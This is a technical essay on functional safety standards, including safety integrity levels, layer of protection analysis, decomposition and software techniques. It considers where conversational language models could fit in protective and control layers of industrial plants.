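# Choosing AI System Architectures by Required Reliability: What Functional Safety Methods Imply for Conversational Models

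## What functional safety is and which kinds of component are compared

Functional safety is the engineering of automatic protection, which includes the sensors, controllers and valves that act when a machine or plant moves towards an accident. Engineers work out how dependable each protective function has to be, then choose parts and development methods to match. The discipline developed around relays and, later, conventional software. Engineers now have to apply it to plants where someone wants to install a large language model, an AI system that takes ordinary text as input and responds with text or commands.

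Operators of a heated mixing tank in a chemical plant might prefer typing their orders to paging through menus. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes such an interface, in which a language model receives requests such as "Please decrease the temperature by 20 % in machine 1", picks one of three predefined software tools, and reads or changes a value on the machine through OPC UA, an industrial communication standard. On fifty test commands, OpenAI's GPT-5 models reached 96 to 98 percent accuracy. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, reached up to 90 percent.

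The command "Switch the heater on" is harmless when a tank is at 40 °C but breaks the tank's temperature rule at 92 °C. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) built fifteen such pairs, each with one command and two machine states that call for opposite answers, and asked four small open-weight models to allow or deny the command. They wrote most of the rules themselves and ran nothing on real equipment. Given the command alone, or the command and the rules, no model could reliably tell the two cases apart. A more capable model would have done no better, because the input is the same in both cases. Any fixed answer is wrong in one of them, and a model that answers "allow" with probability *q* gets on average *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 of the two right, whatever *q* is. When the machine's current readings were added, the models solved between 0 and 13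 of the 15 pairs.

Taukoor and colleagues separate translation, which determines what action the order asks for, from admission, which determines whether the plant may carry it out now. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) had language models supervise a simulated chemical plant during upsets. Ordinary control loops kept flows, pressures and temperatures near their targets. The model sat above these loops and could change their targets, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, start approved procedures, order a controlled shutdown or do nothing. It could not move a valve directly, and a separate program screened every proposal. Below these layers, an interlock automatically halted the plant if reactor pressure passed 3,000 kPa or reactor temperature passed 175 °C.

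A designer could in principle put a language model in any of these places. Deciding which of them can be allowed to depend on one, and what the rest should consist of, requires distinguishing the job a component does in the system from the technology inside it.

### Hazard, risk and the safety function

The vocabulary comes from Part 4 of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC and ISO reproduced the main definitions in TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards republished that report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

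Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, illustrates the difference with a washing machine. The rotating drum is a hazard, but it doesn't hurt anyone while the door is closed. The hazardous event is the door opening while the drum turns, which may cause anything from a wet floor to crushed fingers.

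Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Lundteigen writes it as

Risk*ᵢ* = *Fᵢ* × *Cᵢ*

where *i* labels the hazardous event, *Fᵢ* is its frequency or probability, and *Cᵢ* is a vector of possible consequences, since one event can end in several ways. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, given the current state of the art. Safety then means freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It does not mean zero risk, and somebody has to draw the line: an authority, a company, or society at large.

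The equipment under control is the machine or plant that can do the harm, such as a reactor with its pipes and pumps. The standard treats its everyday control system as separate. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. Lundteigen gives the example "trip the reactor on high pressure", where "trip" means shut down automatically. A transmitter measures the pressure, a safety controller runs the shutdown logic, and an output module commands a valve. The function is that whole chain, so it fails if the valve sticks or if the logic is programmed wrongly. Overfilling the same reactor is a different hazardous event and needs its own safety function.

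A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which safety, as defined above, is achieved. For the reactor, this might mean closed feed valves and falling pressure. Stopping can itself be dangerous. Alhazmi points out that emergency shutdowns expose process units to transient risks as well as halting production, and an aircraft in flight has no safe "off" state.

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on the correct functioning of electrical, electronic and programmable safety-related systems and of other risk reduction measures. Lundteigen finds that boundary too vague to work with and narrows it to active systems that respond to hazardous situations. Under her definition, a dike around a storage tank contributes to safety but not to functional safety. However, the definition must also include control functions that run all the time, because safety depends on them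 in railway signalling and much machinery. So if safety relies on a component, a designer cannot exclude it from functional safety by calling it "control".

### Random and systematic failure

A random failure is a hardware failure that occurs at an unpredictable time because of physical wear or damage. For example, a pressure transmitter may fail because a seal has worn through. Engineers can't predict when a particular transmitter will fail, but with enough identical transmitters in service, they can estimate the failure rate.

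A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can remove it. If a programmer enters the reactor's pressure limit as 30,000 kPa instead of 3,000, the trip will fail every time the pressure rises past the correct limit, in every plant that runs the program. Replacing the computer with another of the same type won't fix the error.

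Software has only systematic failures, because a program does not wear out. The entry *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, explains in a passage taken from an ISO report on reliability that a bug is a fault present from the start, which shows up when certain input data activate it. The computer running the program can still fail at random, so a programmed safety function is subject to both kinds of failure. Adding a second transmitter helps against wear, but adding a second copy of the same conventional program does not help against bugs, because both copies make the same mistake at the same time when given the same readings.

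Language models fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Taukoor and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and two of the four models sometimes gave different majority answers to identical text. This resembles random failure, but it comes from software rather than worn parts. The software usually picks each next word by chance, from probabilities determined by its trained parameters and the text so far. Those probabilities change only if someone changes the model, its settings or its instructions, not if they replace the hardware. Such errors therefore belong with the systematic failures, although "deterministic" describes them poorly.

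Functional safety has been through a similar argument before. Lundteigen recounts that plants built their safety logic from electromechanical relays until the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety professionals doubted that anyone should trust them with protection. Relay circuits were easier to understand and verify. Software was too easy to change, its faults could stay hidden for years until particular operating conditions triggered them, and there was no accepted practice for developing safety-critical programs. Industry and the standards bodies responded with IEC 61508, first published in 1998. The focus moved from random hardware failures to the systematic failures that people introduce during design and development.

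Most of those complaints apply again to machine learning, which also raises a new one that the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 addresses. Data shape a learned function's behaviour more than a written specification does, so the established measures against systematic failure need extending.

### Where functional safety sits in the order of risk reduction

Controlling risk is a loop. Engineers assess the risk, reduce it, and assess again until what remains is tolerable. The IEC 61508 series recognises an order of priority for the reducing:

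1. inherently safe design
2. guards and protective devices
3. information for end users

For the reactor, the first step might be a vessel strong enough for any pressure the reaction can produce, or a smaller quantity of dangerous material. The high-pressure trip belongs to the second step, and warnings and operating instructions to the third. The ranking makes sense because of what each measure depends on when danger arises. A strong vessel works without anything switching on, a trip requires a working chain from sensor to valve, and an instruction works only if someone has read it and follows it.

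Functional safety belongs to the second step. TR 5469 is also limited to that step. It covers AI used inside a safety-related system or in developing one, and contains no method for AI in the first or third step. The amount of risk the protective device has to remove determines its integrity level, which specifies how dependable the device must be.

### The family of standards

IEC 61508 is the generic standard. It has seven parts, of which the first four are mandatory for anyone who wants to comply; Part 3 deals with software. IEC (2010) gives as a major objective of the standard that committees in each industry should be able to develop their own standards from it. Manufacturers use it directly for products that they sell into several industries. Lundteigen maps the sector standards around it, including these:

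- Process plant: IEC 61511, for the companies that design, integrate and run safety systems, mostly from products that already have a certificate.
- Machinery: IEC 62061 or the older ISO 13849, at the user's choice.
- Cars: ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles.
- Rail: EN 50126 for the overall process, EN 50128 for software and EN 50129 for hardware.
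- Aircraft: DO-178C for airborne software, known in Europe as ED-12C, which comes from civil aviation's own tradition.
- Medical devices: IEC 62304, for the life cycle of their software.

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on Part 1 of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC catalogue (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Part 1 will clarify how AI, as a "software technology class", falls within its scope, but its requirements for AI cover only the hazard and risk analysis. For the rest, it refers readers to outside guidance.

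### Three kinds of component

Much protective logic in plants today is ordinary software. Engineers write a specification, assemble the program from a library of certified function blocks, and test it. Designers seeking an alternative can consider three other kinds of component, which differ in how people make them, how they are given their task, and who controls their development.

A conversational model is a general-purpose language model that takes free-form language and returns language or commands. Its supplier, usually another company, trains it on a very large body of text and then trains it to follow instructions. Neither stage is specific to the mixing tank. The plant's engineers specify the task later in a system prompt, a standing written instruction that the model receives with each request. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, the prompt contained the machine credentials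 and a dictionary of parameters, and the model needed no further training. Alhazmi used a two-part prompt. The first part was a general operating procedure that ranked process safety first, then equipment integrity, availability, product quality and economics. The second part described the plant and was generated from its control loops, permitted ranges and alarms. Only the second part has to be regenerated to move the supervisor to a different process.

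That convenience comes with little control over development. The supplier chooses the training data and methods, and if it hosts the model, it also decides when to replace one version with the next. An open-weight model gives the user somewhat more control. Taukoor and colleagues ran all of their open-weight models locally, and a plant that did the same could keep one version for as long as it liked, though it would still have no say in how the supplier trained the model.

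A narrow learned component is a machine-learned model with one task. Its developers first define its inputs, outputs and operating conditions, then collect examples and use a training algorithm to fit the model to them. For example, researchers have trained models to locate faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, the benchmark chemical plant that Alhazmi also used. These models take in measurements and output the likely location of the fault, but they cannot answer unrelated questions or follow instructions.

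Documents specify part of its task, namely the sensors, faults and range of production rates it covers. The rest, including exactly what distinguishes a fault from ordinary noise, is defined only by the training examples. Lundteigen calls this an implicit specification, vaguer than the one behind a conventional safety system. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, goes further in *Artificial intelligence and functional safety* and judges AI software too complex for detailed requirements against which its behaviour could be verified. The plant's owner or a specialist supplier can still control development by selecting the data, deciding when to retrain, and keeping every version with the data used to train it.

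A verified component is software with a machine-checked mathematical proof that it has certain stated properties. The developers start with an exact statement, for example that the controller commands the feed valve closed within one processing cycle whenever the measured pressure exceeds 3,000 kPa. They then produce a program and a proof that it satisfies the statement for every input the statement covers, and a proof checker checks each step. The task is therefore stated explicitly and separately from the code. The developers have the statement, the program and the proof, and when they change the program they must recheck the proof and often repair it.

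A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If an engineer wrote down the wrong limit, or the transmitter reads low, the program can meet its specification while the reactor overheats or bursts. Taukoor and colleagues met a mild version of this problem with an ordinary, unverified program that applied their interlock rules directly. It answered all fifty of their test cases correctly because the same rules had supplied the expected answers. A proof could establish that such a program applies its rules without error in every machine state, but the hazard analysis must establish whether the rules are right for the tank.

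## How a required integrity level is set and divided among components

The hazard analysis that determines the right rules for the tank must also determine how often the equipment may fail to apply them. Engineers express this limit as an integrity level. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Other industries have their own scales, whose levels do not all represent the same kind of thing.

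### The SIL scale

Each SIL has two numerical bands, and how often the function has to act determines which one applies. A reactor's high-pressure trip is normally in low-demand use, meaning less than one demand a year on average. Its target is a probability of failure on demand, the average chance that the trip does not act when the pressure rises. Functions in high-demand use act once a year or more, and functions in continuous use work all the time as part of normal operation. For both of these, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives the bands, each of which includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one:

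| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Engineers often express the low-demand figure as its reciprocal, the risk reduction factor. A trip with a failure probability of 0.005 fails once in 200 demands, so its risk reduction factor is 200. If the pressure rises dangerously once a year, the trip reduces accidents from one a year to one every 200 years.

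The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because that is roughly the number of hours in a year, as Redmill (2000) explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*. The columns correspond at one demand a year. At that rate, a trip that fails once in ten demands lets through 0.1 hazardous events a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is the lenient edge of SIL 1 in the right-hand column. A figure given without its unit can therefore mislead, since 10⁻⁵ is the strict end of SIL 4 as a probability of failure on demand but the lenient end of SIL 1 as a rate of failure per hour.

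A function that may fail more than once in ten demands is below the lowest integrity level. Lundteigen treats a target below 10⁻⁵ failures per demand as unrealistic and a reason to redesign. Railway signalling relies on many SIL 4 functions because few other systems can help reduce the risk, whereas process plants usually have alternatives. In the first edition of the process-industry standard IEC 61511, IEC (2003) told designers to avoid SIL 4 functions where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain over the life of a plant. It advised them to consider a safer process or more layers of protection first.

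### A worked plant calculation

Layer of protection analysis, a method from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety, is a common way to set the required integrity level. Analysts take one hazardous event and estimate how often each possible cause occurs. They multiply that frequency by the probability that each existing layer of protection fails, and compare the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. If the result is too high, the gap determines how much a new safety function must reduce it.

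Suppose that a reactor loses its cooling water once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year, and that the pressure would then burst the vessel. A relief valve, which opens mechanically under excess pressure, fails once in 100 demands. The company tolerates one burst in a million years. Without a trip, the vessel would burst

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year,

so the trip may fail with a probability of at most

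0.000001 / 0.0005 = 0.002.

A failure probability of 0.002 corresponds to a risk reduction factor of 500, which falls in the SIL 2 band. The specification for the trip should state this probability as well as the level, because a trip with a failure probability of 0.008 would also fall in the SIL 2 band, but the vessel would burst four times as often as the company tolerates.

The answer moves easily when the assumptions change:

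| Assumption | Highest failure probability allowed for the trip | Level |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| Relief valve fails once in 10 demands | 0.0002 | SIL 3 |
| No relief valve | 0.00002 | SIL 4 |
| Second cause of overpressure, also 0.05 a year | 0.001 | Border of SIL 2 and SIL 3 |
| Control system also prevents nine bursts in ten | 0.02 | SIL 1 |

Lundteigen's example assumes the weaker relief valve, and for borderline values she chooses the stricter safety integrity level (SIL). The valve gets no SIL because functional safety standards do not cover the design of purely mechanical equipment.

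Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Under IEC's 2003 text, designers should check, for example, whether something that plugs a relief valve could also plug the trip's sensors. If so, the true burst frequency is higher than the product, by an amount the calculation does not give.

### Credit for an ordinary control system

The last row of the table relies on the plant's everyday control system, which was not built as a safety system. When such a system serves as a protection layer, the 2003 text of IEC 61511 requires its risk reduction factor to be below 10 unless the company builds it to the standard. Lundteigen sets 0.1 as the lowest failure probability an analyst may enter. She reasons that nobody can argue an ordinary control system is more reliable than the weakest acceptable safety function. She gives the control system no credit if it caused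 the problem.

The other limit applies when a control system failure could cause the accident. Analysts may not assume that the control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about 0.088 times a year. If the initiating event in the example were a failed temperature controller instead of lost cooling water, the figure of 0.05 would therefore be too low. With 0.088 instead, the trip's probability of failure could be at most 0.0011, which is only just inside SIL 2.

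According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, if the case for tolerable risk needs a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, the control system is safety-related and its owner must treat it accordingly. An episode of the *Functional Safety Podcast* by Kenexis, an American consultancy, calls the clause probably the most disputed sentence in the standard, because it turns control loops with optimistic failure rates into SIL 1 equipment. Another episode covers the standard's limit on credit, under which the same control system may appear at most twice in one accident scenario. A standby controller that takes over from a failed one does not count as redundancy.

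There is a similar limit on the reliability a company can claim for human operators. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action once in ten demands, and accepts one in a hundred only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If the company claims a failure rate lower than one in ten for an alarm, the alarm needs SIL 1 or SIL 2. The operator then counts as part of the safety function, and the hardware and software that support the operator need matching integrity.

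Both limits apply where people already use language models. Alhazmi's supervisor was part of the control layer. A plant could claim a risk reduction factor of less than ten for that whole layer, and no reduction for accidents started by the supervisor's own decisions. If operators read their alarms through a model's summary, and the plant claims that those operators fail only one time in a hundred, the summary becomes part of the safety function.

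### Scales for cars, aircraft and machinery

Car makers use the automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, of ISO 26262. Engineers grade each hazard by severity (how badly it could injure people), exposure (how much of the time the car is in a situation where the failure matters) and controllability (how likely a typical driver is to prevent the harm). Loss of braking on all wheels gets level D, the highest. Loss of the rear brakes alone gets C, loss of the headlights gets B and loss of the tail lights gets A. Hazards below A are classed as "quality management", for which normal good engineering is enough.

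Civil aviation sets the design assurance level by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. The levels run from A, where the failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. DO-178C lists the objectives that software developers must meet at each level.

Machine builders who follow ISO 13849 use performance levels a to e. Each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour, like those in the right-hand column of the SIL table. The level a control circuit achieves depends on its structure, the expected life of its components, how many faults it detects by itself, and its defences against common-cause failures, in which one cause disables two or more elements at once.

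| Scale | Least to most demanding | What sets the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SIL | 1 to 4 | Risk reduction still missing after other measures |
| ASIL | A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| Design assurance level | E to A | Worst effect of a failure |
| Performance level | a to e | Risk that the machine would pose without the safety function |

No exact conversion exists between these scales, though the common charts that line them up are useful for a first orientation. In the reactor example, removing the relief valve raises the trip's required level from SIL 2 to SIL 4, although a burst vessel is no more deadly than before. A level that depended only on the worst effect would not change. The scales also account for human intervention differently. The car scale includes the driver's chance of preventing harm in the grade itself, whereas the plant calculation treats the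 operator as another layer with its own failure probability.

ISO 26262 contains no mapping from ASIL to SIL. Commercial publications often match ASIL D with SIL 3, but disagree over whether ASIL D corresponds to aircraft level A, level B or something in between. The worst hazard on the car scale involves a van full of passengers, while the worst on the aircraft scale involves an airliner full of passengers and fuel. Machinery performance levels come closest to converting numerically to SILs, but level a allows up to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, ten times the limit for SIL 1, and level e ends at 10⁻⁸, where SIL 4 begins.

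Redmill compared three standards from the 1990s that all used integrity levels but derived them from different quantities. IEC 61508 used the necessary risk reduction, a British guideline for car software used how controllable the vehicle would be after a failure, and a British defence standard used a combination of severity and probability. A buyer could therefore learn little from a claim of "SIL 3" unless the seller also named the standard.

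### From the function to its parts

Once the trip has a level, the designer has to divide its allowed failure probability of 0.002 among a transmitter, a controller and a valve. Their failure probabilities add up, because the trip fails if any of the three fails. The designer might allow 0.0004 for the transmitter, 0.0001 for the controller and 0.0015 for the valve.

The level itself does not divide in this way, because a design error in any one of the three can defeat the whole trip. Each therefore needs development methods good enough for SIL 2. According to Redmill, IEC 61508 passes the level from the safety requirement to the function and then to the system that carries it out, and the British defence standard passes it on to the components. HSE extends it to everything the function needs to work, including power and compressed air. Lundteigen says that a controller serving several functions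 must meet the highest level that any of them requires.

An element does not have to inherit the safety function's integrity level if the designer shows that the element's failure cannot disturb that function. If the mixing tank's text interface can change the temperature at which the safety shutdown acts, a misread command can disable the shutdown, so the language model inherits the shutdown's level. The model does not have to inherit that level if a separate controller stores the temperature limit and the designer has evidence that the interface cannot write to it.

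A SIL is the integrity level a function needs, while systematic capability is a rating of what a supplier has achieved against design errors. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) quotes the IEC 61508 definition of systematic capability as a measure, from SC 1 to SC 4, of the confidence that an element's protection against systematic failures meets the requirements of the corresponding SIL. The rating covers one stated function of the element, and only if the user follows the supplier's safety manual. Reeve's example is a temperature transmitter rated SC 2 for measuring 0 to 100 °C to within 2 °C, so the rating gives no confidence in the transmitter at 150 °C.

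That restriction addresses part of a complaint Redmill made in 2000, when sellers had begun to advertise products such as "a SIL 3 pump". He argued that a pump protects nobody until it is in use, and that even a small difference between its old and new uses can make a good record from the old one irrelevant.

A suitable systematic capability is necessary but not sufficient. Reeve shows a sample data sheet for a position sensor with SC 2 and an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0094. Even if its development methods were good enough for SIL 2, this sensor would not qualify for a function with the reactor trip's target, because its hardware alone has almost five times the failure probability allowed for the complete function. The standard also requires a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous faults a group of elements can have and still work. Lundteigen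 calls this requirement "brake pads" against optimistic failure rates. The group can support only the lower of the levels allowed by its fault tolerance and its systematic capability, and the complete function must still meet its failure probability target.

Suppliers can demonstrate systematic capability by following a full development life cycle with the techniques the standard lists for the level, by showing that the element is proven in use, or, for existing software, by meeting a separate set of requirements. An independent assessor then examines the evidence, and Reeve notes that some of the judgements are qualitative.

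Proof from use requires many hours of operation. For hardware failure data, Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company exida of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate that many hours. She adds that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the record. A conversational model whose supplier replaces it every few months would struggle to build such a record, however many people used it.

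### Combining independent parts

Building every element to the level of the whole function is expensive, so the standards let designers meet a high level with independent elements of a lower one. IEC 61508-2 gives two elements of systematic capability N a joint rating of N + 1. Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity What You Need to Know* reproduces the condition that a systematic fault in one element must not defeat the function unless it occurs with a second systematic fault in the other element. Two channels that can each trip the reactor alone may qualify. The designer must justify their independence with an analysis of common-cause failures.

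Combining elements raises the SC rating by at most one level. Under Reeve's reading, three SC 2 elements together reach SC 3, just as two would. The increase applies to the lowest rating, so combining an SC 1 element with an SC 2 element gives SC 2, which the second element already had. A designer also cannot gain further levels by combining elements into pairs and then combining the pairs. Microchip's *Rationale*, guidance from a chip manufacturer, states that an element may count towards such a combination only once.

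The car industry calls its version decomposition. Two independent parts developed to level B can together meet a level D requirement, and engineers label each part B(D) to record the level of the whole. The step from B to D is about the same size as the one in IEC 61508, even though it spans two levels, because the usual rough alignment puts B near SIL 2 and D near SIL 3. ISO 26262 also permits a split in which one part meets level D in full and the other needs only normal quality management. A language model could be the second part, but the first would still have to meet level D in full.

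A further component has to combine the parts' outputs, such as a voter that compares two channels and determines whether the valve closes. The British defence standard that Redmill describes allowed two independent SIL 3 components to provide a SIL 4 function, but the device that combined them had to meet SIL 4 itself. This follows from inheritance, since a faulty voter can make the function fail even when both channels are correct.

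Redmill wrote that someone had recently told him "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" under IEC 61508. He called this dangerous because only the defence standard allowed such combinations at the time. The N + 1 rule in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 permits a restricted form of them. IEC 61511 had meanwhile gone further in one respect. Under a note in its 2003 edition, a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system could together satisfy the need for a SIL 3 function. If the two systems are treated as separate layers, their risk reduction factors of at least 100 and 10 multiply to at least 1,000.

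The note does not fit well with the rule for elements, under which combining SC 2 and SC 1 gives only SC 2. A designer might get a higher rating for much the same equipment by describing two channels as two systems. The rating should depend on evidence that the channels fail independently, which is hard to get for two programs written from one specification or two language models trained on similar text.

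### What a SIL means for software

The SIL table specifies a failure rate, but developers achieve systematic capability mostly by following a prescribed process. For a valve, engineers can check the rate against records of worn valves. For software, Redmill argued that testing could not predict dangerous failures in any practical length of time. He cited a warning by Hamilton and Rees about a tempting argument: the requirement was SIL 3, we followed the process for SIL 3, therefore we have a SIL 3 system. Evidence from the process raises confidence, but in Redmill's view it usually cannot show that the system meets the target. In *Safety Integrity Levels*, a set of lecture notes from Glasgow, Johnson calls the argument circular. Developers follow a recommended process because they cannot measure the software's failure rate, which leaves them unable to measure whether the process succeeded.

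Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, put figures on the objection. He started from a bound on the failure rate of software after a period of testing. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of *r* per hour, and the developers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives *T* hours of testing is e^(−*rT*), so its expected contribution to later failures is *r* × e^(−*rT*). Frequent faults probably come to light in testing, and very rare ones hardly matter afterwards. The worst case lies between them, at *r* = 1/*T*, where the contribution is 1/(e*T*). For *N* faults the failure rate λ therefore satisfies

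λ ≤ *N* / (e*T*), with e ≈ 2.718,

as long as the inputs in later use resemble those in the test.

Bishop applied the bound to a real safety-related system of 200,000 lines, developed by a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. He estimated from the rate of discovery that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. After 1,060 hours of testing, the bound gave 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, whereas the SIL 1 band for continuous use starts at 100,000 hours.

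The bound is a worst case, but Bishop reports empirical arguments that the true rate is at most about ten times better, which would still leave the system below 30,000 hours. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which agrees with the estimate but is far too short to demonstrate SIL 1. The owners could still accept the system because external measures limited the harm from its failures. This is one anonymous project, although Bishop considered its data fairly typical of SIL 1 developments.

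Program size accounted for much of the difference. Bishop calculated that the same process applied to 10,000 lines would leave about 0.05 dangerous faults on average, or one for every twenty such programs. With 10,000 hours of testing, SIL 1 allows up to 0.27 such faults. The same techniques could therefore meet the target for a small program and miss it for a large one, yet the standard recommended techniques by integrity level, regardless of program size.

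Defenders of the standards do not claim that following a process proves a failure rate. According to a note beneath the SIL table for continuous use in IEC's 2003 text, the levels are numerical to give an objective target for comparing designs, but "many systematic causes of failure can only be assessed qualitatively". Lundteigen distinguishes between the uses of the failure probability and the SIL. Engineers use the failure probability in the reliability calculation, which covers only some kinds of failure and depends on uncertain data. They use the SIL to decide how much effort to put into architecture, software, procedures and tools, for which a probability gives little guidance. Reeve defines systematic capability as a degree of confidence and teaches that systematic failures cannot be quantified.

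This is a fair defence of graded rigour, and Bishop's own model supports it. In that model, each step up the scale allows only a tenth as many dangerous faults, so stricter methods at higher levels make sense even if nobody knows exactly how many faults they remove. Bishop wanted a separate term for the integrity of software components and some credit for diverse subsystems. The 2010 edition largely meets both requests with systematic capability and the N + 1 rule, but there is still no measured link between techniques and remaining faults.

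The defence is less convincing for the reactor calculation, because the figure of 0.002 has to cover every way the trip can fail, while the sum over transmitter, controller and valve mostly counts hardware failures. Engineers rely on the development process to make systematic failures rare enough to neglect. That is reasonable for a short trip program built from certified function blocks, because long industrial experience supports it. The grounds are much weaker for a conversational model, because the methods used to develop it have no comparable record in protective systems.

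## How standards and law restrict techniques as risk rises

IEC 61508 translates an integrity level into development methods through tables at the back of Part 3. Each row names a technique, and four columns grade it for SIL 1 to SIL 4. IEC (1997) defined the grades in the text of the first edition:

- Highly recommended (HR): developers who leave the technique out should explain why in the safety plan and get the assessor's agreement.
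- Recommended (R): a weaker recommendation. According to Lundteigen, developers may choose another measure of similar capability without justifying the choice.
- No recommendation, printed as a dash: neither for nor against.
- Not recommended (NR): developers who use the technique should explain why in the safety plan and get the assessor's agreement.

HR is therefore not quite an obligation, and NR is not quite a ban. Both put the burden of argument on the developer, and the assessor can reject the argument. Some rows from the 1997 text show how the demands rise:

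| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods in design | – | R | R | HR |
| Language subset | – | – | HR | HR |
| Structure-based testing | R | R | HR | HR |
| Static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

Formal methods express a specification or design in mathematical notation so that engineers can reason about it exactly. Static analysis examines a program without running it. A language subset is a programming language without the constructs that most often cause errors or make analysis difficult. Part 7 of the standard, which describes the techniques, also grades individual languages. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2009), a reprint of the 2000 edition of Part 7, grades C as R at SIL 1 but NR at SIL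 3 and SIL 4. It grades C as HR at all four levels when used with a subset, a coding standard and static analysis tools. Unrestricted C gets lower grades because of what it lets a programmer write, which a developer can address by restricting the language.

Structure-based testing means choosing tests by which parts of the code they exercise. The 2010 edition divides it into coverage targets. Suppose the reactor program closes the feed valve if pressure exceeds 3,000 kPa or temperature exceeds 175 °C. One test with high pressure executes the closing command. This gives full statement coverage, which is highly recommended from SIL 2. A second test with normal readings covers the other outcome of the decision. Together the two tests give branch coverage, which is highly recommended from SIL 3. Both tests would pass even if a programmer had typed the temperature limit as 1,750 °C. SIL 4 highly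 recommends modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This adds a third test with only the temperature high, and a reading of 180 °C would expose the error.

The tables leave developers some choice. Rows with the same number but different letters are alternatives, and a developer needs only one of them. In the 1997 text, formal methods share a number with structured methods, which are step-by-step design procedures with standard diagrams, so a developer can design a SIL 4 architecture without formal methods. Developers may also use techniques that no table lists. Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended*, a note from a maker of automation equipment, explains that developers must document their choice of techniques for every phase of the life cycle. Some clauses require them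 to justify the choice even if they followed every recommendation.

### Objectives and independence in aircraft software

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, has no comparable list of preferred techniques. It sets objectives, which are results that the developer must demonstrate, such as source code that traces back to requirements. The developer proposes how to meet them and agrees the plan with the certification authority. As the design assurance level rises, more objectives apply, and for more of them someone other than the author has to do the checking:

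| Level | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Most demanding code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |

Level E has no objectives. The number of objectives changes little from Level C to Level A, so the added cost at the higher levels comes largely from independent verification and more demanding versions of the same tests.

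IEC 61508 also requires more independence at higher SILs, but mainly for the final assessment. According to The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for assessors, an independent person is enough at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. The 2010 edition also moved somewhat towards setting objectives. An informative annex lists properties that the techniques should achieve, such as simplicity and predictable behaviour, and grades the evidence for them. The annex suggests that judgement-based testing can be enough at SIL 1 and SIL 2. At SIL 3 the evidence should meet objective criteria where possible, and at SIL 4 it should be the most rigorous available, such as a formal proof.

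DO-178C sets objectives instead of listing acceptable technologies, so it does not prohibit neural networks, but its traceability and coverage objectives are poorly suited to them. A network's trained parameters cannot be traced to requirements, because no written requirement specifies any individual parameter. Coverage is too easy to achieve. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds in fixed loops, so a few tests can execute every statement and branch while exercising almost none of the behaviour learned in training.

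### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

The AI row makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and is NR from SIL 2 upwards. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post from early 2018, gives the same grades for the 2010 edition and applies them to AI in general. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" the use of AI. This overstates the restriction, because the standard makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and its definition of NR allows a justified exception.

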